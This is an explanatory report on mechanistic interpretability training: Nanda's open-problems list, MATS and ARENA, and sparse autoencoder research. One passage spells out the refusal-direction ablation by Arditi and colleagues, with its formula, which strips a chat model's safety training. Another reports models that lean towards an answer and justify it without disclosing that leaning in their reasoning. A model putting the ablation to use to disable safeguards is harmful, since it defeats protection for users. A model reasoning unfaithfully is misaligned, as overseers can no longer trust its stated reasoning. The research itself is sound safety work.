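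In the guide, Nanda suggested that people start by default with replicating a paper and then follow up whatever it left unexplained. He considered starting with an open problem a rougher introduction, suitable for people who were already excited about one. He advised them to choose a problem graded A or B that looked almost too easy, or to try five problems for a day or two each and continue with their favourite.

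Some of the advice is about not fooling oneself. According to Nanda, the most common mistake among junior researchers was to invent an elaborate explanation for a behaviour that had a simple one. A model that seems to understand a sentence may only be using common word pairs or copying an earlier phrase. A beginner should rule these out first, then make many small changes to the prompt and look for results that contradict the explanation.

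TransformerLens saved researchers a lot of programming. Most software for running language models is meant to produce text and does not readily show the model's internal values. To read or replace the output of one attention head, a researcher had to find and modify the right place in that software, and often do it again for a model with a different layout. TransformerLens loads many GPT-style models into one common layout, in which every important internal value has a fixed name. One command runs the model on a prompt and returns all these values. A researcher can also attach a short function to any of the names. When the run reaches that value, the library passes it to the function and continues with whatever the function returns, so activation patching takes only a few lines of code.

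TransformerLens works best for small models. Nanda wrote that a free online notebook could handle models up to GPT-2 medium, about three times the size of GPT-2 small, and that models much above 7 billion parameters were not worth the trouble for a beginner. One entry on the list concerns an 11-billion-parameter model that TransformerLens did not support, and Nanda told readers to "expect major infrastructure pain".

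Beginners could not use the guide or the library to judge whether their results were any good. Nanda wrote that research skill is especially hard to gain without a mentor, but had little time to mentor readers of the list. Nanda suggested they approach PhD students or look for collaborators on the chat service Discord, and mentored mostly through MATS.

### A beginner's problem, worked through

Problem 3.5 reads, in full, "Taking the minimum or maximum of two ints" (whole numbers). Nanda graded it A. A beginner could tackle the maximum like this.

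A beginner can start with a transformer that has one attention head, no MLP layer and vectors of length 32, or about 8,000 parameters in total. The input is two numbers from 0 to 63 followed by an equals sign, and the model has to predict the larger number. There are only 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible inputs, so the beginner can train on most of them, use the rest to check that the model has not just memorised the answers, and later test an explanation on all of them. Nanda's advice for reinforcement learning, to interpret the smallest model that works, is just as useful here, so there is no reason to use a bigger model if this one learns the task.

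Before looking inside, it helps to think about how one would do the task with the same parts. A natural guess is that the attention head attends to the larger number and copies it to the output. Leaving aside word order and the equals sign's own contribution, the scores for the 64 possible answers are

scores = A_a · C(a) + A_b · C(b)

Here A_a and A_b are the attention weights on the numbers a and b, and C(x) is the list of 64 scores that the head would add if it attended only to x. The weights come from a single attention score s(x) for each number:

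A_a / A_b = e^(s(a) − s(b))

If the guess is right, s(x) rises steadily with x, and the highest score in C(x) is for x itself. The beginner can calculate both by multiplying the model's matrices, without running the model. So the first experiment is to plot the 64 values of s and a 64-by-64 heat map of C, which should have a bright diagonal.

Pictures alone would not confirm this explanation. If s rises by 0.5 from each number to the next, the head puts over 99% of its attention on the larger number when the two are ten apart, but only 62% when they are neighbours such as 31 and 32. Most of the model's mistakes, if it makes any, should therefore be on neighbours. The beginner can also swap the two attention weights by hand, which should make the model answer with the smaller number.

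The explanation is a good answer if it correctly predicts the model's output on nearly all 4,096 inputs, including those the model gets wrong, and the swap works. If the swap often fails, the explanation is missing something. For example, the head might copy large numbers more strongly than small ones, which would help it get neighbours right even when its attention is almost evenly divided. The beginner would then have to add this to the explanation and test it again.

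Training such a model should take minutes on a free notebook, and the other calculations take seconds. Nanda estimated that the work would take a few days to two weeks, and nearly all of that time would go into learning the tools, finding bugs and checking the explanation.

Other people have worked on this problem. Bailey's spreadsheet links to a notebook about it and, from July 2023, to work on the maximum of a longer list. Somebody had also begun to formalise that work in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. That goes well beyond a beginner's exercise and was possible because the model was so small.

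### How many problems people took up

Nanda did a good deal to promote the list. In the guide for the weekend hackathon, Nanda told participants to find a problem they liked and jump in, and introduced a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, as partly an advertisement for the series. About a year after publication, the introduction had a score of 104 from readers' votes on LessWrong, while the first five area posts had between 16 and 39. Votes are a crude measure, but many people who liked the idea probably never got as far as the problems.

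Bailey explained in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* that the spreadsheet was mainly meant to let people scan all the problems quickly and sort them by difficulty. It should also help them find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. One column lists finished work, and another lists people who have started on a problem or would like to. The Coda table also has a column for people who want help. For either table, people submit entries as comments, and a maintainer adds them.

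In the 2025 version of the spreadsheet, the first 98 rows have about 17 sign-ups, the latest from May 2025. The list reached students who were not yet in the field. One wanted to write a bachelor's thesis about a model that plays the board game Othello, and another was doing a project for an introductory AI safety course.

Finished work was less common. In July 2023, only 12 of the 200 problems (6%) had any listed. That month, somebody opened a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, on what the share would be at the start of 2025. The market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), resolved at 14%. Its creator had found 29 problems with listed work, 28 in the spreadsheet and one only on Coda, and rounded 14.5% down. The market had stood at 23% before it closed, so traders had expected more, though there were only eight of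 them.

The list actually has 339 entries, so the 29 are closer to 9% of it. In May 2026 the Coda table's *Card View for COP* showed finished work under only 13 entries, because results that people had added to the spreadsheet never reached Coda.

Readers choosing for themselves seem to have mostly picked algorithmic tasks, which Nanda had described as much easier than real language models and less useful, but a great way to practise. The 2025 spreadsheet lists finished work for at least 11 of the 33 problems on algorithmic tasks, six of the 38 on circuits in real models, and none of the 23 on toy language models. Algorithmic tasks suit people who work without a supervisor, because the right answer is known and a beginner can see whether an explanation works.

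### Why the count can mislead

The market's title includes the word "solved", but its creator counted any problem with an entry under existing work, and some of those entries fall short of a solution. The contributor of the entry on modular subtraction (subtraction that wraps around, as on a clock) claims only "a partial solution". The entry on training one model on several tasks lists a paper that "may tackle" the problem. The entry on continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lists related work and a preliminary hackathon project. One write-up on how transformers add numbers is listed under two problems.

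There are filing errors too. The row for problem 3.3, on modular addition, links to work on finding the maximum of a list, which belongs under 3.5. The one problem that the market's creator found only on Coda was listed as "6.2". Coda drops final zeros, and the entry with finished work is really 6.20, on detecting induction heads automatically. If the spreadsheet already had work under 6.20, the creator counted that problem twice and the correct total was 28.

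Other errors make the count too low. Problem 6.47 is to build on Arthur Conmy's work on finding circuits automatically by repeated path patching. ACDC does essentially this, but the Coda table still lists nothing under it. A researcher who solves one of these problems has little reason to report it to a volunteer's table, and may never have heard of the table.

Even a more complete count would not measure the list's influence. Conmy, for example, was already working on the problem ACDC addresses when Nanda wrote it down. The list's influence is less clear for problem 8.8, on whether the methods for transformer circuits work on a decision transformer, a model that chooses actions after being told how much reward to aim for. Joseph Bloom took up this subject for his capstone, the independent project at the end of the ARENA course, and explained in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* that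 a colleague, Paul Colognese, had suggested it. Colognese may have read the list, but Bloom's work came at least as much from a course and a conversation, so counting it as a success for the list would overstate the list's influence.

Bloom's experience is also a check on the time estimates. Nanda had graded the problem B, which means at least several weeks. In the follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom reported spending four months on a system for training decision transformers to solve simple grid puzzles, including some time on an approach that failed. Bloom had a suitable model to interpret only after that work. The project was bigger than the one-line problem requires, but the main obstacle was training the model. TransformerLens helps little with training, and beginners who use GPT-2 small can skip that step because the model is already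 trained.

### Work that probably began with the list

The best evidence that the list had an effect is a person who signed up for a problem and then produced a result. In September 2024 someone offered to work on problem 4.4, about what happens in a toy model of superposition when some features are much rarer than others. The same row now links to a LessWrong post on that question. In August 2024 someone signed up for problem 3.6, on how a model rearranges lists, and that row has a document whose contributor offers help with access. The spreadsheet does not list who contributed the finished work, so these could be coincidences, but the simplest explanation is that the volunteers completed it.

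The hackathon contributor spent a weekend in July 2023 on the problem about continuing sequences and found that, for several kinds of sequence, the model used some of the same components, including one attention head that produced the next member. The contributor called the work "rushed and crude" and hoped to continue it. The spreadsheet also links to a post on how GPT-2 small handles time and to a December 2023 paper that continued the post's work on such heads, so the paper seems to build on the post rather than the hackathon project. The list put these related efforts in one row, which was part of what Bailey wanted, but it is hard to tell whether the list started any of them.

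The modular subtraction project was a student's final project for a course at Yale. Work like this may never become a paper, but Nanda told readers that even a failed project was "a big win" if they learned from it. A count of finished work leaves out everyone who spent two weeks on a problem, wrote nothing up, and then either went on to do better research or found that they did not enjoy it.

It also leaves out the people who signed up and stopped. One volunteer signed up for five superposition problems within three weeks in spring 2023. The Coda table lists finished work on only one of the five, and the spreadsheet credits that work to someone else, Lewis Smith. A public list makes it easy to start a problem and just as easy to drop it, because no mentor expects a result. REMIX participants, by contrast, had colleagues in the room and a fixed end date.

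In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the introduction saying that the list was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list did not mention sparse autoencoders, which Nanda by then considered one of the more interesting areas. Sparse autoencoders affect about a third of the list, since 108 of its 339 entries are about superposition or what individual neurons respond to. Newer lists followed, including the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

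The old list and the spreadsheet stayed online, but the spreadsheet did not include Nanda's warning at the top. At least five people signed up for problems in its first 98 rows after Nanda stopped recommending them. In April 2025, one of these people chose five-digit addition, which already had a full write-up in the next column.

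## MATS interpretability streams, 2022 to 2026

MATS gives participants someone to ask whether a problem is a good choice and whether a result is right, which Nanda's list did not. Participants work full-time for two to three months, mostly in Berkeley or London. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now means Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The host of The Cognitive Revolution put the number of alumni at 446 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd. Their subjects range from the theory of agents to AI policy, and interpretability is one of the larger ones.

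### How the program works

Researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and universities apply to be mentors. MATS decides whom to accept and how many participants each may supervise, and the mentors choose their participants. In summer 2023, 461 people applied and 60 went on to do research with 15 mentors (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). One mentor accepted nobody because they thought none of the applicants were good enough.

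That was four participants per mentor, more than Redwood had planned for each of its researchers during REMIX. But MATS mentors had volunteered to supervise, chosen their own participants, and had months rather than weeks to work with them. The ratio has also improved. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 participants and 57 mentors, which is fewer than two participants per mentor.

Even so, participants see little of their mentors. Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors often had only an hour or two a week for technical discussion, and about half the participants said their mentors discussed only the broad outlines of a project. MATS employs its own staff to fill some of the gap. At first these were coaches who didn't tell mentors what participants said to them, because people may hide their difficulties from someone who will later judge them. From winter 2023–24 MATS mostly replaced the coaches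 with research managers, who meet participants weekly and keep the mentor informed.

Participants receive a stipend, housing and an office. The stipend was $40 an hour in summer 2023. MATS cut it to $30 the following winter after alumni said they would have come for about $13.50 on average, and the savings paid for roughly 18 more places. The survey covered only alumni, so it missed anyone the original stipend had been too low to attract. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. That computing budget is far more than studying GPT-2 small requires, so projects have evidently become more expensive since the time when a free online notebook was enough.

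Halfway through the program, each participant writes a research plan that describes a risk from AI, explains how the research could reduce it, and sets out a project. In winter 2023–24, alumni graded the plans out of 100, with 20 points for the account of the risk and 40 for each of the other two parts. The median grade was 76. Participants could reuse the plan in a grant application, and MATS considered the grade when deciding who could stay on.

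The main phase ends with a symposium. In 2023 and early 2024 participants gave ten-minute talks, and by summer 2025 everyone presented a poster and ten teams also gave talks. Participants can then apply for an extension, now six to twelve months long, in which they work more independently. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants. Interpretability researchers often need the extension because ten weeks is too short to finish a paper.

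### Getting into Nanda's stream

Nanda asks applicants to do some research before he accepts them. For his August 2025 call, they had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. They could study beforehand for as long as they liked. Nanda wanted a clear account of a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, and ideally he would learn something from it. He strongly recommended using language models because he wanted to see how well applicants would work with the tools they would have in practice. By contrast, MATS forbids using a language model to write any part of its general application unless a particular test allows it.

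About 32 applicants would then enter a paid, five-week online phase. They would spend the first three weeks part-time, reading papers, attending talks and working with one another on projects lasting a few days, and the last two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda would take the roughly eight people with the best sprint projects into the main phase. The winter 2023–24 version was similar, with 30 people entering and ten continuing. In its first weeks, participants also watched Nanda do research in live sessions, and the successful pairs kept working on their sprint projects afterwards.

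The sprint takes a lot of time, but the work is close to the job itself. Twelve hours are enough to show whether someone can run an experiment and report the result honestly. Over two weeks, Nanda can also see whether they drop an idea that isn't working and whether they get on with a partner.

Of those who left in summer 2025, by Nanda's count, five found another MATS mentor, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor who worked on the indirect-object circuit and ACDC, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda does not take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Jay Bailey, who made the spreadsheet of Nanda's open problems, went through the training in winter 2022–23 and did not get in, but said the experience had helped with deciding whether to pursue interpretability in the long term. Nanda warns applicants that some people find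 the competition very stressful, and that they must largely organise their own time because he has more than 30 participants and is the only mentor.

People admitted through this process have varied backgrounds. Of 33 participants in Nanda's four most recent cohorts, nine were machine-learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven were undergraduates, five had been software engineers and two had been quantitative traders. Five of the eight participants in summer 2025 had done hardly any interpretability before. Some participants, such as Conmy and Joshua Engels, had already written several papers in the field.

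### Ninety minutes a week

In the main phase, each pair writes a paper and meets with Nanda for an hour and a half a week. With four pairs, Nanda spends six hours a week meeting with eight researchers, plus some time on messages between meetings.

Nanda thinks this can be enough because a supervisor can supply the research skills that take longest to learn. People can learn to code and run experiments mostly by doing it. It takes far longer to learn which problem to choose, when to abandon it, which experiment would rule out a rival explanation and when the evidence is strong enough, because months may pass before anyone discovers that a choice was bad. But using this judgment takes very little time, so a supervisor can apply it to several projects at once. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the trouble that the philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop had in reaching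 general claims.

In August 2025, Nanda counted about 50 junior researchers he had mentored and more than 30 MATS papers he had supervised, with 15 at top conferences. Many of the papers were too recent to have finished peer review. Seven of his alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, including Conmy, who worked for him at Google DeepMind. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a later description of the stream, gives the number of people he had mentored as about 60.

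Nanda gave these figures in a call for applicants, and they describe people he had selected by watching them do research. They are good evidence that the stream produces papers at a high rate, but much weaker evidence about how many of those people needed the stream to become researchers.

One of the projects Nanda is proudest of found a cheap way to remove a chat model's safety training. The researchers, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, ran open models on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the internal activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a single direction r, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every activation x as the model ran:

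x′ = x − (r · x) r

The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. The project found an internal variable that strongly controls whether a model refuses, but it did not explain how the model decides that a request is harmful. Nanda reports that the work led to projects at several frontier companies, including a paper from Meta on fixing the weakness.

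### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, probably the MATS paper that did most to change what interpretability researchers worked on. MATS lists it among the research that emerged from the program, and one of its five authors, Lee Sharkey, was a mentor there in both winter 2022–23 and summer 2023. MATS can reasonably claim some credit for the paper, but the central idea was older than the project. Sharkey had earlier worked on it with toy data at the company Conjecture.

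Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations x from small models in the Pythia family. Each sparse autoencoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x′ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one direction in the dictionary, c lists the strength of each direction in the current activation, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training makes this quantity small:

‖x − x′‖² + α Σ|c_i|

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. With a larger α, the network uses fewer directions for each activation but reconstructs it less accurately. The researchers fixed the length of every row of M, because otherwise the network could make the second term tiny by shrinking c and enlarging M.

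To check whether people could interpret the directions, they used an automatic test OpenAI had developed. A language model reads passages on which a direction is strongly active and writes a short explanation, such as "apostrophes". Another model gets only the explanation and predicts how active the direction will be on each word of other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The sparse autoencoder's directions scored higher than single neurons, random directions and those found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers, perhaps because later features are more complex, or because they are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

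A direction can have a neat description and still play no part in what the model does, so the researchers also tried patching. They returned to the indirect-object task and swapped in features from a contrasting prompt. To change the model's answer by a given amount, they needed to change less of its activation than with directions from a standard statistical method. But the model's predictions got worse when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, so the dictionary had missed things that the model was using.

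Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, weeks later, in October 2023. They applied nearly the same method to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and obtained more than 4,000 features. They studied some of these in great detail, including one that responds to Arabic script. In a blind comparison, people found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The Anthropic group's analysis was more detailed than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who had shown that the method gave sensible results in models with many layers.

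Researchers would have had sparse autoencoders by the end of 2023 without the MATS paper, which limits how much credit the program deserves. But the method became more believable because two groups got similar results on different models. The MATS paper also showed that people outside a large company had the resources to work on sparse autoencoders, and many of them soon did.

MATS lists several such projects from summer 2024. In Nanda's stream, Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann modified a common type of sparse autoencoder that allows exactly k active features per token, so that a comma gets as many as a rare technical term. Their version, BatchTopK, sets the limit for a whole batch. If k is 32 and the batch has 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 32,000 strongest features wherever they occur. Tokens that need more features can use more, while the average stays at 32. This improved reconstruction in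 GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, but left open whether sparse autoencoders were useful.

### A negative result in 2025

Engels took up that question as a MATS participant, with Subhash Kantamneni, Nanda and others. MATS lists their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), with its winter 2025 research. Sparse autoencoders are hard to judge partly because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check a dictionary against. The researchers instead tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task that had known answers.

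The task was probing. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts some property of the text, for example whether a statement is true. A simple one computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w and b come from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. To use a sparse autoencoder, one replaces x with the strengths of its features. If these features match real concepts, the probe has an easier job. It can find the one or two that matter and ignore the rest, while an ordinary probe has to find the right direction among thousands of dimensions.

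This advantage should be largest when the training data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested four such conditions:

- There were few labelled examples.
- One answer was much more common than the other.
- Some of the labels were wrong.
- The test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

Sparse autoencoders won on some datasets, but with many datasets and methods, some wins are likely by chance. Someone using probes in practice also has to choose a method before knowing the test result. So the researchers compared the best combinations of probes they could build with and without sparse autoencoders. They found no way of adding sparse autoencoders that consistently improved the results.

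The researchers then looked at uses where a readable feature seemed to have a natural advantage, such as noticing that a dataset was badly labelled or that a probe had learned an irrelevant shortcut. Sparse autoencoders seemed to help at first, but when the researchers put similar effort into simple methods without them, those methods worked about as well.

The paper doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are useless, and Kantamneni and colleagues say that they may help with other tasks. People also often use sparse autoencoders to discover what to ask, whereas they can use a probe only once they have a question. Still, this was a fair test on a problem where the method should have done well. It is also to the stream's credit that Nanda co-authored the paper after supervising much work on improving sparse autoencoders.

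### Nanda's change of direction

According to the description of his stream, Nanda became more pessimistic in mid-2024 about "ambitious" interpretability, meaning the complete reverse-engineering of a model, and more hopeful about work with a practical use. He added the warning to his list of 200 problems at about the same time. His stream now does less basic research on methods. More of its projects study the broad behaviour of a model, which Nanda calls model biology, or try to solve a safety problem such as detecting deception.

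The opening topic in Nanda's *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* (2025) is models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For a beginner studying such a model, the obvious first step is to read that reasoning. In the August 2025 call for applications, Nanda advised applicants to start with the obvious method and use sparse autoencoders only when something simpler would not work.

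Another winter 2025 project was far from circuit research. Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. They found preliminary evidence that a model in these cases leans towards one answer and then justifies it, without mentioning that leaning in its reasoning. The rate of such cases was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length first.

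The basic experiment does not require access to a model's activations. It is useful to people who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning, but it is not mechanistic interpretability by the usual definition. Later MATS figures that count Nanda's stream as an interpretability stream therefore include some work of a different kind from what he supervised in 2023.

### Other interpretability streams

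Lee Sharkey, now at the company Goodfire, still works on the more ambitious goal. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, projects in this stream should build on Sharkey's current ideas or at least draw on them. One of these ideas is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts, so that only a few parts are needed to explain what the network does with any one input.

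Another is minimum description length, the principle that a good explanation is both accurate and short. Kola Ayonrinde and Michael Pearce applied it to sparse autoencoders with Sharkey in 2024. The usual training method rewards activating few features at a time, which favours enormous dictionaries. In the extreme, the dictionary has one entry for every training example, so it never needs more than one feature but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues also counted the bits needed to state which features are active. Naming one entry out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million about 20, so a bigger dictionary is better only if it saves more bits elsewhere than it adds. On images of handwritten digits, this measure favoured features for line segments over features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

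Participants in Sharkey's stream work to advance an existing research program, while those in Nanda's can choose from a broad range of problems. Sharkey's approach leaves newcomers with less to decide and makes projects more likely to build on one another, but it also makes a project's value depend heavily on whether Sharkey is right. Sharkey writes that the group is not yet confident it has found the right type of description to minimise.

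Conmy's stream is closer to Nanda's in spirit, and Conmy looks for people who want to make interpretability useful. Conmy talks through project ideas with each participant and tries to pair newcomers with others, including people from earlier cohorts who have stayed for the extension. Conmy was first one of Nanda's MATS participants, then a colleague, and then a mentor, so the program has begun to produce some of the supervisors the field lacked in 2022.

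### Interpretability's share of the program

In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third were evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. In winter 2023–24, interpretability of some kind featured in 52% of presentations and took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37%, according to MATS, nearly double its share the previous summer. Nanda's stream, with ten of the 63 participants, made up a good part of that 37%.

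MATS decided that it was supporting too much interpretability research and announced that it would move towards evaluations, oversight and control. It wanted a varied set of research approaches, so that some would succeed if others failed. It also worried about its own influence. It estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers in the world, and a program that admits 60 people at a time can unintentionally shift the balance of a field that small.

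The change came with the selection of mentors for winter 2024–25. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 participants between them, for about 80 places. Twelve outside advisers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7 out of 10, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to add variety. Interpretability researchers were accepted less often than other applicants, although interpretability's share of participants was larger than its share of mentors. MATS later wrote that it had reduced interpretability's share deliberately. The advisers' ratings and MATS's own choices probably both contributed, but the published account does not separate their effects.

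MATS at first kept its advisers' names private so that they would be frank. A commenter objected that without names, outsiders could not judge whether to trust the process, and MATS later named some of the advisers. The objection was strong because these few people helped decide how much of the next generation would work on interpretability.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability made up about 26% of the program under way in January 2026, just behind evaluations at 27%, but did not specify whether these were shares of mentors or participants. At the end of that program, MATS (2026) sorted the 54 posters by subject and put 17 under interpretability, more than under any other heading.

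| Program | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | About 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks on mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks on interpretability of any kind | 52% |
| Winter 2026 | Kidd's estimate for the program, unit not specified | About 26% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters that MATS classed as interpretability | 31% |

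The broader figures suggest that interpretability's share fell from about half to under a third in two years. The number of people fell less, because MATS grew from 63 participants to 87. If talks and posters are a fair guide to what participants worked on, about 33 worked on interpretability in early 2024 and about 27 in early 2026. Mechanistic interpretability proper may have fallen further, since several of the 2026 posters under that heading were about whether one can trust a model's written reasoning.

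### Central application review in 2026

Until 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 program, MATS received about 2,200 applications and began to filter them centrally. A language model first removed people who clearly fell short. For technical research with experiments, which includes most interpretability, a language model then graded the remaining applications, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

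score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical skills grade was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS lowered an applicant's research grade if their experience was far from the streams they wanted. About 600 people went on to apply to particular streams. The streams still made the final choice, and MATS made about 120 offers.

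MATS (2026) evaluated the process in 31 unsigned analyses, written with access to application records and mentors' ratings from several cohorts. In these analyses, interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Mathematics makes up only 7% of the central score (0.35 × 0.20), so the score may rank some good interpretability applicants too low.

Applications are a poor guide to later performance. In three earlier cohorts, everything MATS could measure about an application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Scores on a programming test helped predict who was admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. One reason is that mentors rate only admitted applicants, most of whom did well on the test. In winter 2023–24, 40% of those admitted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of all applicants. The test could still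 be useful for rejecting people who cannot program, even if it does little to predict how the rest will perform.

Nanda kept his separate selection process, which can be compared with the score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 23 of his trainees also went through the central system. The score would have rejected 14 of them, yet eight of those 14 made at least one stream's ranking of people it might take, as did five of the nine who passed. Those rates are almost the same, at 57% and 56%, compared with 19% among everyone who reached the final stage in this track.

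According to the analysis, the score correctly placed the 14 below the bar. But the score defines that bar, so this does not show that they were worse researchers. Nanda's own stream may also have done most of the ranking, in which case the result mainly reflects his preference for the people he picked. To find out which selection method is better, MATS would need to compare how people chosen by each method perform under mentors who do not know how they were selected.

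## ARENA, 2023 to 2026: a taught course with an interpretability core

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches skills that MATS mentors mostly expect applicants to have already. About 30 people at a time spend four or five weeks in London, working in pairs through programming exercises on how to build, train and study neural networks. They need to know Python and some mathematics but do not have to bring a research idea. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend.

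Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, also wrote the exercises that Nanda's guide recommended to readers of the 200 problems. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall trace the curriculum to Redwood Research's MLAB bootcamp and a deep-learning course by Jacob Hilton, and much of the interpretability part to Nanda's free material. So someone who followed Nanda's guide at home may have done many of the same exercises as someone who attended ARENA in London.

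### From the basics to the capstone

The first week, which experienced people may skip, covers the basics. Students learn PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and practise backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training should change each weight. The second week covers transformers and interpretability. The third covers reinforcement learning. Students program agents that learn from rewards, and they use similar methods to train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. The fourth week covers evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Students write a multiple-choice test and build an agent out of a language model. In the last week they do a capstone, usually a replication of a paper or a small project of their own.

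Most days start with a lecture, followed by pair programming. Students can call a teaching assistant over with a chat message. In the evening they rate how the pairing went, and ARENA's software uses the ratings to assign the next pairs.

Interpretability's share of the course has shrunk. In the second course, in May and June 2023, it took up eight of 24 taught days. ARENA added the evaluations week in autumn 2024, and interpretability now gets one week out of four. O'Rourke and McDougall concluded in 2023 that the course gave interpretability too much weight compared with other safety research. They thought newcomers liked mechanistic interpretability partly because programs like ARENA had produced so much teaching material for it.

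### The interpretability exercises

Students first write GPT-2 from scratch. An attention head computes a query vector q_i for the current position and a key vector k_j for each position it can attend to. It turns their dot products into attention weights:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m≤i exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the sum covers only position i and the positions before it. A student who forgets this limit gets a model that does very well in training, because it can attend to the token it is supposed to predict, but cannot generate text. A good check on the finished code is to load OpenAI's published GPT-2 weights into it and see whether it produces sensible English.

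The next task is to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. An input of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again works better than ordinary text, where a model has many other ways to predict the next word. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second copy only from the first. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head should attend to the token that followed it the first time, which is 49 positions back. With Nanda's library TransformerLens, a student can record every head's attention weights and rank the heads by how much they attend 49 positions back.

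This finds the heads but does not explain how they work. In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head attends to a position whose copied information matches the current token. If the student disables the earlier head, the induction head should stop working.

Students then reproduce Redwood's indirect-object circuit, which makes GPT-2 small answer "Mary" and not "John". The model's final state is a sum, so they can divide the difference between the two names' scores into one contribution from each component. Leaving aside some rescaling, the contribution of head h is

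o_h · (u_Mary − u_John)

where o_h is the head's output at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the directions that the unembedding uses to score the two names. The heads with large positive contributions are the name movers. This calculation misses heads that affect the answer only through later heads, so students find those by patching, first whole components and then single connections. ARENA (2026) suggests applying the method to another circuit, or improving path patching, as a capstone.

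The indirect-object exercise is good practice in carrying out an analysis, but students can look up the answer. It does not test whether they could choose a behaviour worth explaining, or recognise a wrong explanation without a published circuit to compare it with.

The exercises on superposition use toy models, typically one that must represent five features in two dimensions. If all five features are active most of the time, the model represents only the two most important. If each is rarely active, the model can represent all five by spacing their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. A student can then train a sparse autoencoder on the two-dimensional activations and check whether it finds the five directions, which are known because the student built the toy model.

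Students also train linear probes and try inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations as it runs. A probe may find a direction that separates true statements from false ones even if the model doesn't use it. If adding that direction to the activations changes the model's answers, that is some evidence that the model does use it.

In early 2026 ARENA completed what it called its biggest expansion so far. The additions to the interpretability week included two recent techniques:

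- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. It is easy to use, but its answers can be plausible and wrong.
- An attribution graph is a map, for a single prompt, of which features influenced which later features and the output. Researchers usually build it with a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers.

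McDougall also wrote a chapter called Alignment Science, which has five sets of exercises that take a day or two each. They cover emergent misalignment (bad behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on), the causes of misaligned behaviour, reasoning models, the "psychology" of language models, and agents that investigate other models. ARENA says some of this is not really interpretability. The course has thus moved in the same direction as Nanda's MATS stream. The topics ARENA listed for the interpretability week in autumn 2026 include probes, steering vectors and "pragmatic interpretability", but not sparse autoencoders.

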